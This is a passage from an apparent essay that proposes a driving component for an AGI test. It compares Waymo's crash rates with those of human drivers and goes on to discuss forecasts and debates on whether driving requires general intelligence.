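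Britain's Automated Vehicles Act 2024 sets a higher standard than the average driver. Under the Act, the government's safety principles must aim for automated vehicles to be at least as safe as "careful and competent" human drivers. British law defines careless driving with nearly the same phrase, so courts have long experience of applying it to particular incidents. They can ask, for example, what a careful and competent driver would have done when a child ran into the road. It's much harder to calculate a crash rate for such drivers, because nobody records how many miles people drive while sober and attentive.

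Waymo gives this as its reason for not publishing such a rate, although it does compare its software with a model of an unimpaired driver whose eyes are always on the danger. It has also reconstructed fatal crashes from Chandler, Arizona, in simulation, replacing each driver in turn with its software. Waymo says the software avoided all the crashes when it replaced the driver who started them, and 82 per cent when it replaced the other driver. A tester could use reconstructions like these to apply the legal standard, as long as somebody other than the developer chose the crashes.

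The crash rate is the best main measure for the three-part test because it comes from real traffic and doesn't depend on an examiner's idea of good driving. Bad drivers raise the average human crash rate, so the tester can require a rate well below it.

### Making the crash rates comparable

The crash rate is the number of crashes divided by the miles driven. Most of the work is making sure that both are counted the same way for human and machine drivers.

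Companies often have to report contacts that a human driver would never mention. California's utilities regulator counts any contact, however minor. *Waymo's California Rides Hit A Record, But Empty Miles Are Piling Up* (Hubbard, 2026) reports that, by this count, Waymo had 6.0 collisions per million miles in the third quarter of 2026. Comparing this with the four police-reported crashes per million miles for human drivers would make Waymo look worse than people, but Waymo's figure includes minor contacts that human drivers wouldn't report to the police.

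The tester also has to count crashed vehicles instead of crashes, because a collision between two cars is one crash but involves two drivers. Waymo points out that in 2022 the United States had 1.9 police-reported crashes but 3.3 crashed vehicles per million miles. A robotaxi that crashed as often as the average car would look about 70 per cent worse than people if the tester compared it with the lower figure.

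Human and machine driving must also be compared on similar roads in similar places. Crash rates are higher in dense city centres than in suburbs, and a fleet that never uses freeways has to be compared with people driving on ordinary streets.

Finally, people don't report all their crashes. IIHS estimates that around half of all crashes, and a third of those with injuries, are never reported to the police. One remedy is to scale up the human figure. If 32 per cent of injury crashes go unreported, the true number is about 1.47 times the reported number (1/0.68). This assumes that people in San Francisco fail to report crashes about as often as people elsewhere. The other remedy is to exclude the machine's minor crashes, but then someone has to judge which ones a person would have reported.

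### The IIHS study

The most useful independent comparison is *Rise of the machines* (Teoh, Kidd and Riexinger, 2026), from the Insurance Institute for Highway Safety (IIHS), a research group funded by American insurers. It covers July 2021 to December 2024 and starts with 1,692 reports about Level 4 vehicles that companies had sent to the federal road safety regulator. After merging duplicates, Teoh and colleagues had 977 incidents. They excluded any that happened off public roads, involved a person driving, or were not really crashes, such as a parking gate coming down on a car. They also excluded two with missing descriptions, which left 736 crashes.

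They then read the description of each crash and asked whether a reasonable person would have reported it to the police, ignoring the cost of the car's delicate sensors. They answered "yes" or "maybe" for 159 crashes. Waymo vehicles were in 89 of these, including 64 in which the Waymo had no human driver inside. Teoh and colleagues could calculate a crash rate only for Waymo, because no other company publishes its driverless mileage.

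The human figures combine police-reported crashes from state databases with mileage from federal statistics for the same urban areas and years. They exclude freeways, which Waymo's driverless cars did not use at the time. The table gives the results.

| Area | Driverless Waymo miles (millions) | Waymo crashes | Waymo crashes per million miles | Human crashes per million miles | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
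| Phoenix | 28.2 | 31 | 1.10 | 4.63 | 76% lower |
| San Francisco | 16.0 | 25 | 1.56 | 2.40 | 35% lower |
| Los Angeles | 5.2 | 6 | 1.16 | 4.01 | 71% lower |
| Austin | 0.6 | 2 | 3.60 | 3.48 | About 4% higher |
| All four | 50.0 | 64 | 1.28 | 4.06 | 68% lower |

Waymo had 64 crashes in 50 million miles, and people driving the same distance at the overall human rate would have had about 203. Waymo's miles were spread across the cities differently from human miles. Weighting each city's human rate by Waymo's mileage there reduces the expected number to about 192, which still puts Waymo's crash rate 67 per cent below the human rate.

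In two-vehicle crashes, Waymo's cars drove into the back of another vehicle twice, a rate 91 per cent below the human one. Other vehicles hit them from behind 13 times, which is 40 per cent below the human rate, but that difference could be due to chance. The study includes only three crashes with cyclists, too few to show whether Waymo is safer around them.

The gap between Phoenix and San Francisco probably reflects differences in the human figures as much as differences in how the cars drove. Waymo drove mostly within the city of San Francisco, while the human figure covers the whole urban area, including Oakland. If people crash more often in the dense city than in its surroundings, the study understates Waymo's advantage there. In Phoenix, the study may overstate it. Arizona requires a police report once damage reaches $300, compared with $1,000 in California and Texas, so the human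 count there probably includes more minor crashes.

### How far to trust 64 crashes

If Waymo had driven another 50 million miles in the same way, it would probably not have had exactly 64 crashes again. For a count of *N* independent crashes, we can approximate the 95 per cent interval by dividing and multiplying the rate by e^(1.96/√*N*). For 64 crashes, this factor is about 1.28, which gives Waymo a 95 per cent interval of about 1.0 to 1.6 crashes per million miles. The human rate comes from some 900,000 crashes, so its random error is negligible. Waymo's rate is therefore between 60 and 75 per cent lower than the human rate, which matches the interval that Teoh and colleagues give.

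Chance therefore cannot explain the overall result. The result would also hold under a somewhat stricter standard. If bad drivers caused half of all human crashes, removing those crashes but keeping all the miles would lower the human rate to 2.03, still above the top of Waymo's interval.

The figures for single cities are much less certain. Waymo's 25 crashes in San Francisco are consistent with a rate anywhere from 4 to 56 per cent below the human one. In Austin, Waymo had 2 crashes, and the human rate would give 1.9 over the same mileage, so the result there is little evidence either way.

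A bigger worry is the judgement about which crashes people would have reported. Teoh and colleagues judged that people would clearly have reported only 25 of the 64 crashes and might have reported the other 39. Counting only those 25 would make Waymo's rate 88 per cent lower than the human rate. The researchers also judged that people would not have reported 308 other crashes involving driverless Waymo cars. Including them all would raise the rate to 7.4 per million miles, much higher than the human rate.

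The size of Waymo's advantage depends on their judgement, but they would have to be wrong about 139 of the 308, or 45 per cent, to cancel it out. That seems unlikely. Across all companies, the reports mention police involvement in 16 per cent of the crashes they excluded. If the same share of Waymo's excluded crashes belonged in the count, its rate would be about 2.3 per million miles, still 44 per cent below the human rate.

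Another limit is that the 50 million miles included no freeways, where 22 per cent of police-reported human crashes in these areas happened. Nearly half of Waymo's crashes were on roads with a speed limit of 25 miles per hour or less, compared with 8 per cent of the human crashes. This suggests that Waymo did more of its driving on slow streets than people did, but there are no mileage figures by speed limit to confirm it.

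The Waymo was also empty in 31 of the 64 crashes, so nobody in it could be hurt. This lowers the figure for crashes with injuries, which was 81 per cent below the human one. It doesn't affect the overall rate of 1.28 in the same way, because an empty car can still be damaged. Having fewer people in cars that crash is good for public safety, but it isn't evidence of skilful driving.

### Waymo's own figures

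Waymo publishes a larger data set, covering 271.3 million driverless miles in five metropolitan areas up to the end of June 2026. The crash reports and mileage are public, but the company chose the methods and did the calculations. Waymo reports 0.67 injury crashes per million miles, 82 per cent fewer than the 3.77 for human drivers. Crashes in which any vehicle's airbag went off were also 82 per cent less common. Its cars had about three crashes with a serious injury or a death, 95 per cent fewer than the 58 or so that human drivers would have had over the same distance.

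The reduction in injury crashes is almost identical to the 81 per cent in the IIHS study, but the rates for human drivers and for Waymo's cars are both more than twice as high. The human rate is 1.49 injury crashes per million miles in the IIHS study and 3.77 in Waymo's analysis, which corrects for unreported crashes and gives more weight to the parts of each city where its cars drive most. The difference is largest in San Francisco, where the human rate is 1.27 in the IIHS study and 6.71 in Waymo's analysis. Correcting for unreported crashes would raise 1.27 only to about 1.9, so most of the difference presumably comes from the weighting by location.

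Waymo's adjustment is reasonable, because a taxi in central San Francisco should be compared with people who drive there. But it shows how much a tester's choices can change the human standard. A robotaxi with 3 injury crashes per million miles would be more than twice as dangerous as human drivers by the lower San Francisco figure and less than half as dangerous by the higher one. So the tester has to choose the streets and the adjustment before seeing the machine's results.

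The airbag figures help with the problem of empty cars, because a Waymo's airbags go off whether or not anyone is inside. Waymo's advantage on this measure is about the same as on injuries. Underreporting should also matter less, because drivers are less likely to fail to report a crash that serious. Airbag crashes would therefore be a good measure for the three-part test, once a machine has driven far enough to have had some.

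### Why deaths need far more miles

The IIHS study found no fatal crashes involving Level 4 vehicles in 50 million miles, but that is too short a distance for the result to mean much. Human drivers on the same kinds of street were involved in 4,895 fatal crashes in 222 billion miles, or about 2.2 per 100 million miles. At that rate, people driving as far as Waymo did would average 1.1 fatal crashes and have a one in three chance of having none.

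In 2016 Kalra and Paddock, in *Driving to Safety*, a report from the RAND Corporation, worked out how many miles would be enough. Let *R* be the chance that a car drives one mile without a death. The chance that it drives *n* miles without one is *R*ⁿ. If the car has driven *n* miles without a death, a tester can say that it is at least as reliable as *R* with confidence *C* = 1 − *R*ⁿ. Solving for *n* gives

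*n* = ln(1 − *C*) / ln(*R*).

Americans had 1.09 road deaths per 100 million miles in 2013, so *R* is 0.9999999891. With *C* at 95 per cent, *n* is about 275 million miles. By the same calculation, showing a success rate of 95 per cent takes 59 successes in a row.

The 275 million miles must all be free of deaths. By the same method, one death raises the requirement to about 435 million miles, and two raise it to about 580 million. Measuring the death rate takes many more miles than showing that it is below the human one. Kalra and Paddock calculated that a tester would need to observe 96 deaths to estimate the rate to within 20 per cent. A fleet with the human death rate would have to drive 8.8 billion miles to have that many.

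A test fleet of 100 cars driving day and night at 25 miles per hour would need 12.5 years to cover 275 million miles, and 400 years to cover 8.8 billion. Kalra and Paddock therefore concluded in 2016 that test drives alone could not show that a car was safe before its release. That is still true for a new company with a small fleet, but no longer for Waymo, which drove 33.3 million miles in California alone in the third quarter of 2026, according to Hubbard. At that pace it would cover 275 million miles in about two years.

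Waymo's 271.3 million miles are very close to Kalra and Paddock's figure, but this does not show that its death rate is below the human rate. Their figure applies only if there have been no deaths, and their human rate covers the whole country, including rural roads and freeways. Waymo says it hasn't driven far enough to compare deaths alone, and it combines deaths with serious injuries.

Ordinary crashes are much more common than fatal ones, so their rate can be measured much sooner. At the human rate in the IIHS study, about 740,000 miles without a police-reportable crash would be enough to show with 95 per cent confidence that a machine crashes no more often than people do. Waymo drives that far in California in about two days. The difference matters because Waymo keeps changing its software, and its figures combine many versions. A tester could check within weeks whether a new version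 crashes more often, but would need years to check whether it kills more people, and by then Waymo would have replaced it.

### Remote assistance

A crash rate measures how often a car crashes but not how much help it had. Waymo's cars can contact a person elsewhere for help in confusing situations. Hubbard reports 161,824 stops for remote assistance in California in the third quarter of 2026, or 4.9 per 1,000 miles. At that rate, a person who drove 10,000 miles a year would need help about 49 times a year.

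Whether remote help counts against the car depends on what the helper does. The chair of SAE's committee on the levels gave Autonomous Vehicle Engineering (2021) the example of a driverless car blocked by a double-parked vehicle. If a person in the operations centre steers the car round it with a joystick, that is remote driving, and the car is only at Level 3. If the person tells the car to pass and the car steers itself, that is remote assistance, and the car is at Level 4. BSI (2023), the British standards body, similarly excludes driving and urgent safety interventions from its definition of remote assistance.

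If the helpers keep to that definition, they can't be the reason that Waymo's cars brake in time for a child. They could still prevent some crashes by telling a car what to do in a confusing situation before it makes a mistake, and they certainly help it finish trips. Waymo says an independent audit found its remote assistance in line with the industry's best practice. That is some reassurance about safety, but a tester can't learn from it how well the car would drive without help. Testers can't learn this from the federal data either, because the data don't separate remote driving from remote assistance.

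The three-part test should treat remote helpers the same way as a harness that contains human ideas. The company would have to disclose every contact with a helper. A trip that needed such contact would count towards the crash rate, since the car was on the road, but not as a trip the machine completed by itself.

### Blocked traffic, construction zones and places not served

A self-driving car that stops in the middle of a junction because its software can't determine how to proceed may hold up a bus or an ambulance without causing a crash. Waymo's figures include the crash if another vehicle hits the stopped car, but not the delay it causes. A test that counts only crashes therefore rewards excessive caution. Human examiners avoid this by marking learners down for hesitating, and a test for machines could do the same by timing trips and recording how long the car blocks a lane. In California,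 Waymo's collisions fell in the third quarter of 2026 while complaints rose, according to Hubbard.

Cars can also have a good average and still drive badly in rare situations. In 2026 Waymo issued a recall over how its cars behaved in freeway construction zones, and it kept its service off freeways for more than two months, until the end of July. Human drivers make mistakes in construction zones too, but their mistakes vary from person to person. A fault in shared software can affect the whole fleet on the same day, because the cars are likely to make the same mistake. The interval around the 64 crashes doesn't account for this because it assumes that crashes are independent.

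Waymo still leaves freeways out of its published comparison because it has driven too few miles on them. It also says that the cities in its data get no appreciable snow. Denver gets a lot of snow, but Waymo's service there opened after the period the data cover.

A company's crash rate covers only the places it serves. Analysts cited by Quartz (2026) note that Waymo's cars drive only on city roads it has already mapped. When Waymo decided to enter Germany, it planned to start by mapping the streets and testing with specialist drivers at the wheel, according to AFP's *US robotaxi firm Waymo plans to launch in Germany* (2026). A visitor from Phoenix could hire a car at a German airport and drive away without this preparation. Preparing a city carefully is a sensible way to run a taxi company and may be one reason for the low crash rate, but the rate then measures the car together with the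 company's preparation.

### Tesla and the Chinese operators

There is too little data to compare Waymo fairly with its competitors, because the American regulator requires companies to report crashes but not mileage. The IIHS study includes 41 driverless crashes for Cruise, owned by General Motors, which stopped its driverless service in October 2023 after one of its cars dragged a pedestrian. Without Cruise's mileage, nobody outside the company can tell whether 41 crashes was a lot.

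The same gap rules out a comparable rate for Tesla's robotaxis. Tesla's figures for its supervised driving software are no substitute, because they measure the safety of the software together with a person at the wheel who could intervene. The two together could be much safer than the software alone, but they may not be, since IIHS warns that people who supervise such systems become inattentive and trust them too much.

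Chinese operators such as Baidu run large robotaxi services, but American reporting rules don't cover driving in China. Even if Baidu published all its crashes and miles driven in Wuhan, a tester would still need the crash rate of human drivers on the same streets, corrected for unreported crashes. The lack of a comparable rate isn't evidence that these cars are better or worse than Waymo's.

### A pass mark for the driving part

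A driving test needs to measure both how safely a car drives and how large an area it can drive in. It should report the two separately, because a very safe car that can only drive in a small area could pass if they were averaged.

For safety, the top of the 95 per cent interval for the machine's crash rate should be below the human crash rate on the same roads. A tester who wants the machine to match careful drivers could require the top of the interval to be below half the human rate. City streets, freeways and bad weather should each have their own result. The tester, not the company, should decide which minor crashes to leave out, ideally without knowing which company's car was involved.

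To test the range of conditions the machine can handle, the tester could draw 200 trips at random from all the trips licensed drivers in the country make, including those at night, in snow and on roads the company has never mapped. The machine would have to complete at least as many as the median licensed driver, and any trip it did not attempt would count as a failure.

Waymo would probably pass the safety part on city streets in the places it serves, even if the limit were half the human rate. It has not yet published data on enough freeway driving to show how it would do there. It would fail the range part, because most of the 200 trips would begin somewhere its cars do not go.

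## What passing a driving test says about general intelligence

Waymo's cars crash less often than human drivers in the cities they serve, and they can do almost nothing except drive. A machine can therefore drive in some places without being generally intelligent. But some people suspect that driving everywhere people do is "AGI-complete", meaning that only a general intelligence could do it.

### Whether only a general intelligence can drive

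The term "AGI-complete" is a variation on "AI-complete", which Fanya Montalvo coined by analogy with the NP-complete problems of computer science. A fast way to solve any NP-complete problem would also solve every other problem in a large class quickly, because mathematicians know how to translate those problems into it. Nobody knows how to translate other intellectual tasks into driving. The closest attempt is a joke by Viliam, a commenter on kraemahz's *Is full self-driving an AGI-complete problem?* (2022), who proposed settling whether X is better than Y by putting two gates, labelled X and Y, in front of a fast-moving car. Without a real translation, calling driving AGI-complete is only a guess about how hard it is. People used to make the same guess about computer vision, much of which narrow systems now do well.

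Blaise Agüera y Arcas uses "AGI-complete" in another sense. According to Musser, he applies it to language because a machine that masters language gains much wider abilities. Mastering driving has no such effect, since learning to merge does not help a car do algebra.

kraemahz suspects that driving is AGI-complete because of rare events and other people. Current systems can follow lanes and avoid obstacles, but on unrestricted roads a car also has to predict what people will do, including people who want to stop it. They might box it in, throw paint at its cameras, or pose as road workers to steal its cargo. The road may have a sinkhole or debris from a landslide. Such events are too varied for a company to collect examples of them all, so the car may have to work out what is going on.

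Driving in unfamiliar places raises the same problem. A woman who grew up in Karachi told another commenter, ChristianKl, that drivers there who are waiting at a red light on a quiet road drive off immediately if a motorcycle tries to stop beside them, because the rider may be a mugger. A visitor could learn this custom from one sentence, but only because they already know about muggers.

Commenters also raised good objections. ChristianKl points out that driving only requires decisions that people make in a few seconds, which leaves out most of what a general intelligence does. Another commenter, quanticle, doubts that people handle hostile strangers well either, and asks what you would do if someone stood in front of your car to delay you. A machine that has to match the median driver only needs to handle a fake road worker as well as that driver, who would probably stop.

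Waymo's robotaxis, which already carry passengers in more than a dozen cities, are the obvious counterexample to the claim that driving is AGI-complete. Srikanth Thirumalai, who runs Waymo's onboard software, told Axios in *Waymo says there's no AI shortcut to self-driving* (2026) that better AI alone would not have been enough. Waymo combines cameras with radar, lidar (which measures distance with lasers) and detailed maps. Thirumalai says that "end-to-end" systems, single neural networks that turn sensor data directly into steering, did not meet Waymo's safety standard. Tesla, Wayve and Waabi are relying on such systems. As Axios notes, Waymo has a commercial interest in standards that favour its head start. But if Thirumalai is even partly right, a good part of safe driving comes from seeing well and knowing the road in advance, neither of which takes much general intelligence.

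Waymo's success doesn't completely settle whether driving requires general intelligence, because its cars in California still stop for remote assistance about once every 200 miles. The situations that cause these stops may be the ones that need general intelligence, which remote human operators then supply. Ordinary city driving is therefore not AGI-complete, but Level 5 driving without any help still might be.

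### Missing robotaxis as evidence against AGI

Rodney Brooks argued in *AGI Has Been Delayed* (2019) that an AGI should be able to drive, though a car could drive itself without being an AGI. If so, AGI cannot arrive before self-driving does. Brooks quoted Chris Urmson, the former head of Google's self-driving project, who expected driverless cars to spread over the next 30 to 50 years. The experts in a recent book by Martin Ford predicted AGI by about 2099 on average. Since Brooks thought driving was a very low bar for AGI, he concluded that even they were wildly optimistic.

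The argument is valid if the definition of AGI includes driving, but its dates were less well supported. A reader pointed out that Urmson also expected small driverless services within five years, and that the 30 to 50 years was how long they would take to spread. Brooks replied that such services would not be Level 5. He was right, since there is still no Level 5 car.

A 2023 post on the Effective Altruism Forum framed the argument as a question of probability: if AGI were coming by 2030 or 2035, how likely is it that Level 5 driving would still be unsolved in 2023? Driving seems much narrower than general intelligence, so one would expect machines to master it early. The lack of Level 5 driving in 2023 would then be evidence that AGI is further away.

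The strength of this evidence depends on how surprising the absence of Level 5 cars was. Suppose someone gave AGI by 2035 a 50 per cent chance, and thought Level 5 cars would be missing in 2023 with a probability of 80 per cent if AGI was coming by 2035 and 95 per cent if it was not. Their absence multiplies the odds of AGI by 0.80/0.95, or 0.84, so the probability falls from 50 to about 46 per cent. To justify a large fall, one would have to be confident that Level 5 cars come at least 12 years before AGI. A commenter on the post gave a good reason not to be confident of this, which is that twelve years earlier neural networks were a minor field and recognising what was in a photograph was still a hard research problem.

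The assumption that narrow abilities come first looks less plausible in late 2026. OpenAI's models solved a famous problem about fluid flow before any company had a car that could drive wherever a typical person could. One would expect something like this from Moravec's paradox.

### Small computers and fatal errors

Daniel Kokotajlo, an AI forecaster, had already argued that AGI might be easier to achieve than robotaxis. He defined AGI as a program that could replace a remote worker and do every important remote task better than the best people. His standard for robotaxis was at least a million ordinary taxi rides a day with nobody watching and ready to take over.

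One of Kokotajlo's reasons was that a car has to carry its computer, while a language model can run in a data centre. He estimated that Tesla's 36-watt chip uses 0.36 kilowatt-hours in ten hours of driving, less than 1 per cent of a 55 kilowatt-hour battery. A computer that drew ten times the power would use over 6 per cent of the battery, and one that drew a hundred times the power about 65 per cent. He admitted that this was a rough calculation and that the cost of the chips might matter more.

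Kokotajlo's other reason was that driving errors can kill people, whereas a chatbot that words a message badly can apologise. He thinks we would probably have had robotaxis already if cars and people were indestructible, as in a video game. There would be no chatbots if companies had to shut down any that insulted more than ten users.

Neither of the milestones Kokotajlo compares, a million driverless rides a day and AGI, has been reached. Hubbard reports about 51,000 driverless Waymo rides a day in California in September 2026. In February, Waymo's *Ready to Ride* (2026) gave a target of more than a million rides a week by the end of the year, which is about a seventh of Kokotajlo's daily figure. No system clearly meets his definition of AGI either, since even the best models tested on real work by Epoch AI fell short of Epoch's standard for an employee.

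Kokotajlo was probably too pessimistic about small computers. He thought it might be nearly impossible for a network that fits in a Tesla to drive as well as a person, but Waymo's low crash rate suggests that better sensors and maps can make up for much of what a small network lacks. His point about errors has held up better. It matters for the test because a company may keep its cars off a road where a mistake would be intolerable, even if the cars could drive it better than most people.

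### Christiano's bets

In early 2016 the AI researcher Paul Christiano bet at even odds that people would be able to hail self-driving cars in ten American cities by July 2023. Almost everyone he asked thought he was too optimistic, so he made about a dozen such bets. He lost them because Phoenix was the only city that clearly qualified.

Christiano concluded that the gap between "pretty good" and "actually good enough" is much larger than it looks from outside a field, and he decided to trust sceptics slightly more. But he rejected the popular lesson that self-driving was an easy problem that experts had wildly overestimated. Most of the experts he had spoken to expected him to lose, and he thinks driving could easily be as hard for a machine as engineering or science.

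Christiano made a new forecast after losing. His median estimate for robotaxis reaching ten of the 50 largest American cities was about two and a half years away, roughly the beginning of 2026. Waymo reached its tenth metropolitan area in February 2026, though riders in the newest four needed an invitation. By October, according to Waymo's *From the road* (2026), anyone with the app could take a ride in San Antonio, San Diego and Tampa. Metropolitan areas are not quite the same as the 50 largest cities, but the forecast was wrong by months at most. His 2016 forecast had been about three years too early, a smaller error than that of people who concluded in 2023 that robotaxis were decades away.

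### Karpathy's march of nines

Andrej Karpathy, who led AI development for Tesla's self-driving software from 2017 to 2022, uses driving as a case study of why AGI may take longer than demonstrations suggest. In an October 2025 interview, he recalled a perfect demonstration ride in a Waymo around 2014, many years before the cars were in public service. He calls the process of improving reliability a "march of nines" because each additional nine takes about the same effort, so going from 90 to 99 per cent is about as much work as going from 99 to 99.9. He thinks his team gained two or three nines in his five years at Tesla.

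Driving requires very high reliability, which can be measured by the number of nines in the success rate. People on American city streets have about four police-reported crashes per million miles, so if a success is a mile without such a crash, they succeed 99.9996 per cent of the time, or five nines. A car with two nines (99 per cent) would crash about once every hundred miles. By comparison, the best models score 85.8 per cent for consistency on *Humanity's First Exam*, which is less than one nine (90 per cent), although the exam favours questions that models get wrong.

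Karpathy expects equally slow progress towards reliability in serious software engineering, where a mistake can expose millions of people's personal data. Christiano disagrees, because programmers can test their code and think again before anyone uses it, and most jobs don't consist of snap judgements that nobody can check. AI companies' revenue so far supports Christiano. Dwarkesh Patel, who interviewed Karpathy, takes it as a sign that automating common office tasks is enormously valuable, even though models learn those tasks inefficiently. Customers evidently don't wait for 99.999% reliability when someone can correct the mistakes. Karpathy's warning applies better to work where nobody can, such as driving, and so to a test of AGI that includes it.

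He also said in 2025 that Waymo had very few cars because they were uneconomical, and that staff in operations centres did more of the work than passengers realised. The fleet has grown quickly since then. Staff at Waymo's former rival Cruise reportedly stepped in remotely every 2.5 to 5 miles in 2023, compared with every 200 miles at Waymo. The companies may count remote help differently, but that alone is unlikely to explain such a large gap.

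### Learning to drive in 20 hours

A tester could also measure how quickly a machine learns to drive. Patel argues in *The data black hole at the center of AI* (2026) that learning from little data is one definition of intelligence, and that today's models are terrible at it. A teenager can learn to drive with about 20 hours of practice. Patel writes that Waymo and Tesla have needed at least 1,000 to 10,000 times as much data as a teenager, even counting the teenager's 16 years of physical experience.

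The ratio depends on what counts as data. A teenager awake 16 hours a day for 16 years has been awake for about 93,000 hours. Waymo's 271 million driverless miles, at 25 miles per hour, are about 11 million hours. That is more than 500,000 times the teenager's driving practice but about 120 times the teenager's waking life. Reaching Patel's figure requires counting Tesla's much larger fleet, or Waymo's simulated miles and its test drives with people at the wheel.

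Critics of the comparison say that a teenager who learns to drive in 20 hours is adapting knowledge built up over years about how objects move and what people want. In a 2018 experiment, Dubey and colleagues tested how much such knowledge helps by redrawing a simple video game so that players could no longer recognise ladders, monsters and other objects. Players took under two minutes to finish the original game and more than 20 to finish the redrawn version.

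Patel replies that people with a general education can learn a new skill from few examples, while a model already trained on the internet still needs huge numbers of them for each skill. He argues that evolution can't explain the difference, because the human genome is about three gigabytes and a leading model takes up terabytes. Sight and hearing can't explain it either, he says, because blind and deaf people are just as intelligent. His point about sight is weaker for driving, which blind people can't learn however intelligent they are.

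Bigger models do learn from less data, but Patel thinks this can't close the gap. He relies on an equation that researchers at DeepMind fitted to the results of training language models:

*L* = *E* + *A*/*N*^α + *B*/*D*^β.

Here *L* is the model's error, *N* is its number of parameters, *D* is the amount of training data, and the other letters are constants, with α about 0.34 and β about 0.28. When a developer splits a computing budget between size and data to minimize error, the size term is about 0.8 times the data term. An infinitely large model would have no size term, so its data term could grow to 1.8 times its old value without increasing the error. *D* could then shrink by a factor of 1.8^(1/0.28), which is about 8. Patel's figure is about 10. Both factors are far smaller than 1,000, but the equation describes language models, and nobody knows whether driving follows it.

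In an exchange on LessWrong in 2026, the AI safety researcher Steven Byrnes accepted that 20 or 30 hours of lessons is an unfair comparison and proposed a fairer one. A learning algorithm would spend the equivalent of 18 years in virtual worlds, watching videos and reading books, and then get 30 hours in a car. Byrnes said no existing algorithm would then be able to drive, or someone would have done this instead of what Waymo and Tesla did. Another participant replied that such a system might be possible but too large for a car's computer. They gave a 60 per cent chance that an existing kind of algorithm, with more than 1,000 times the memory of Tesla's hardware, could learn to drive as well as a human from about two years of varied driving, which is several hundred times what a teenager needs.

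### Making a general model learn to drive

Byrnes's comparison suggests a stricter driving test. The developer would enter the same model and harness as in the other two parts, without special training for driving. The model would read the highway code and then have 20 hours of practice, first in a simulator and then in a car with an instructor who could brake. It would then drive unfamiliar routes, and the tester would compare it with people who had just had the same 20 hours, rather than with experienced drivers, because the test measures learning.

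The main advantage of this version is that it would exclude Waymo's software. However, outsiders can't easily tell whether a developer has trained the model on driving. Training on videos of traffic is fair, since teenagers have watched traffic from the passenger seat for years, but training on millions of miles of steering data is not. The tester could make that data less useful by changing the vehicle, for example so that the steering wheel turns the back wheels instead of the front ones. People would be clumsy for an hour or two and then adjust, while few companies would have recordings of such a vehicle to train on.

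A general model could also pass by writing its own driving program, or training a small network to drive, instead of steering the car itself. Kokotajlo expected general AI to produce robotaxis in roughly this way. This loophole might be worth keeping, because a model that built a competent driver within the 20 hours, without borrowing existing driving software, would show more general ability than one that just steered well.

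### General models that drive

Many researchers have tried to get vision-language models, which take in pictures and text, to drive. Results depend on whether the test is open-loop or closed-loop. In an open-loop test, the model proposes a path through recorded traffic, whereas in a closed-loop test its steering changes what it sees next, so small errors can build up. *Bench2ADVLM* (Zhang, Jin and colleagues, 2025) ran closed-loop tests on driving versions of these models, in simulation and on physical vehicles, and found that their performance was still limited.

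*Think at 5 Hz, Act at 20 Hz* (July 2026) describes a simulated driving system in which a small controller that steers 20 times a second works alongside a slower language model. The controller had not trained in two of the simulated towns, but the language model and the vision system had trained in all of them. In those two towns, the system completed 84 and 94 per cent of its routes on average, compared with 41 and 31 per cent for an older system. On long routes it completed 85 per cent, but it hit so many vehicles and ran so many red lights that its overall score was about 3 out of 100. The older system scored 6, largely by standing still.

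The most relevant attempt to combine driving with general ability is *Qwen-Drive-1.0* (2026), by Alibaba's Qwen team and Huazhong University of Science and Technology. The team wanted one model that could both drive and talk to passengers, so that a car would need only one computer. They started with a general model of 4 billion parameters and added separate modules for 3D perception and planning. When they trained only the perception module, the system perceived 3D scenes poorly, which suggests that general training had not taught the model enough about the layout of a street. They then trained the general model too, mixing general examples with driving ones to preserve its other abilities, which it largely kept.

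The finished system scored 90.7 out of 100 on NAVSIM, which grades short planned paths in recorded traffic. The team describes the system's potential for closed-loop driving only as promising. The planning module learned from about 2.83 million five-second trajectories. If none overlapped, they would total about 3,900 hours of driving, roughly 200 times the teenager's practice. This is far less than Patel's comparison would suggest, so a general education may help machines learn to drive too. But the general model also trained on about a million other driving examples, and good scores on recorded traffic fall far short of showing that a car is safe.

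None of these systems would qualify for the stricter test, because their makers trained them to drive. *VLN-AVP* (2026) comes closer. It uses a general model without further training to navigate a car park, and reports that this works reliably in closed loop. Parking is done at low speed, however, and *VLN-AVP* notes that earlier systems of this kind usually could not run in closed loop or on real vehicles.

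Speed is a serious obstacle for general models. In *Claude plays robotics*, Berman, Ilie and colleagues (2026) gave several leading models control of robots, though not cars. The models mostly failed when they had to move the joints themselves. They did better when they directed a program that controlled the robot's walking, and the best scored 54 out of 100 on tasks such as navigating a maze. Without extended reasoning, the models could issue only one command every 2.5 to 5 seconds. A car at 30 miles per hour travels 34 to 67 metres in that time. In an informal trial with a car and a course of cones, some general models drove straight over the cones, and Claude did not allow for the time it spent thinking.

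Berman and colleagues expect rapid improvement, and stronger models have appeared since their tests. Some models could already train a working controller for a four-legged robot in four hours, so exploiting the loophole in the stricter test may be the easiest way to pass it.

### What a pass and a fail are worth

Passing a driving test is strong evidence of general intelligence only if narrow machines would rarely pass it. Narrow machines already drive well on mapped city streets, so a pass there is almost no evidence of AGI. A pass on 200 trips drawn from the whole country would be more impressive, but a company with enough cars, maps and time might manage it without building anything that could hold a conversation. A pass in the stricter version would be much better evidence, even though it would cover only one skill, because the model would have learned a difficult physical skill at something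 like human speed.

A fail is harder to interpret, because a machine can fail for reasons that have little to do with intelligence, some of which the tester can check for. If the machine drives well in a simulator that waits for each decision but crashes in one that doesn't, it understands driving but is too slow. If it succeeds with lidar but fails with cameras, it can't see well enough. In both cases it should fail the driving part, since traffic doesn't wait and people can drive by sight. But the tester shouldn't conclude that the machine lacks general intelligence, just as an examiner wouldn't conclude that about an adult who has never learned to drive.

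## Testing social understanding and social interaction

A driver has to guess what strangers will do in the next few seconds. Someone who shares an office with five people for a year also has to know what each of them believes, who has fallen out with whom, and when to keep quiet. Social competence includes at least three abilities: working out what one person thinks, keeping track of relationships within a group, and acting well with people over time. Someone can have one of these without the others. A con artist may understand people very well but treat them badly, and a kind, popular colleague may be slow to notice a feud. Burnell and colleagues place all three abilities under one faculty, social cognition, but a single score would hide these differences.

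### Where Sally will look for the marble

Psychologists' standard test of theory of mind is the false-belief task. In the best-known version, Sally puts a marble in a basket and leaves the room. While she is away, Anne moves the marble to a box. The child being tested has to say where Sally will look for it. The right answer is the basket, because Sally still believes the marble is there. Children usually begin to get this right at about age four. The task works because Sally's belief differs from the child's own, so a child who just says where the marble is gets it wrong.

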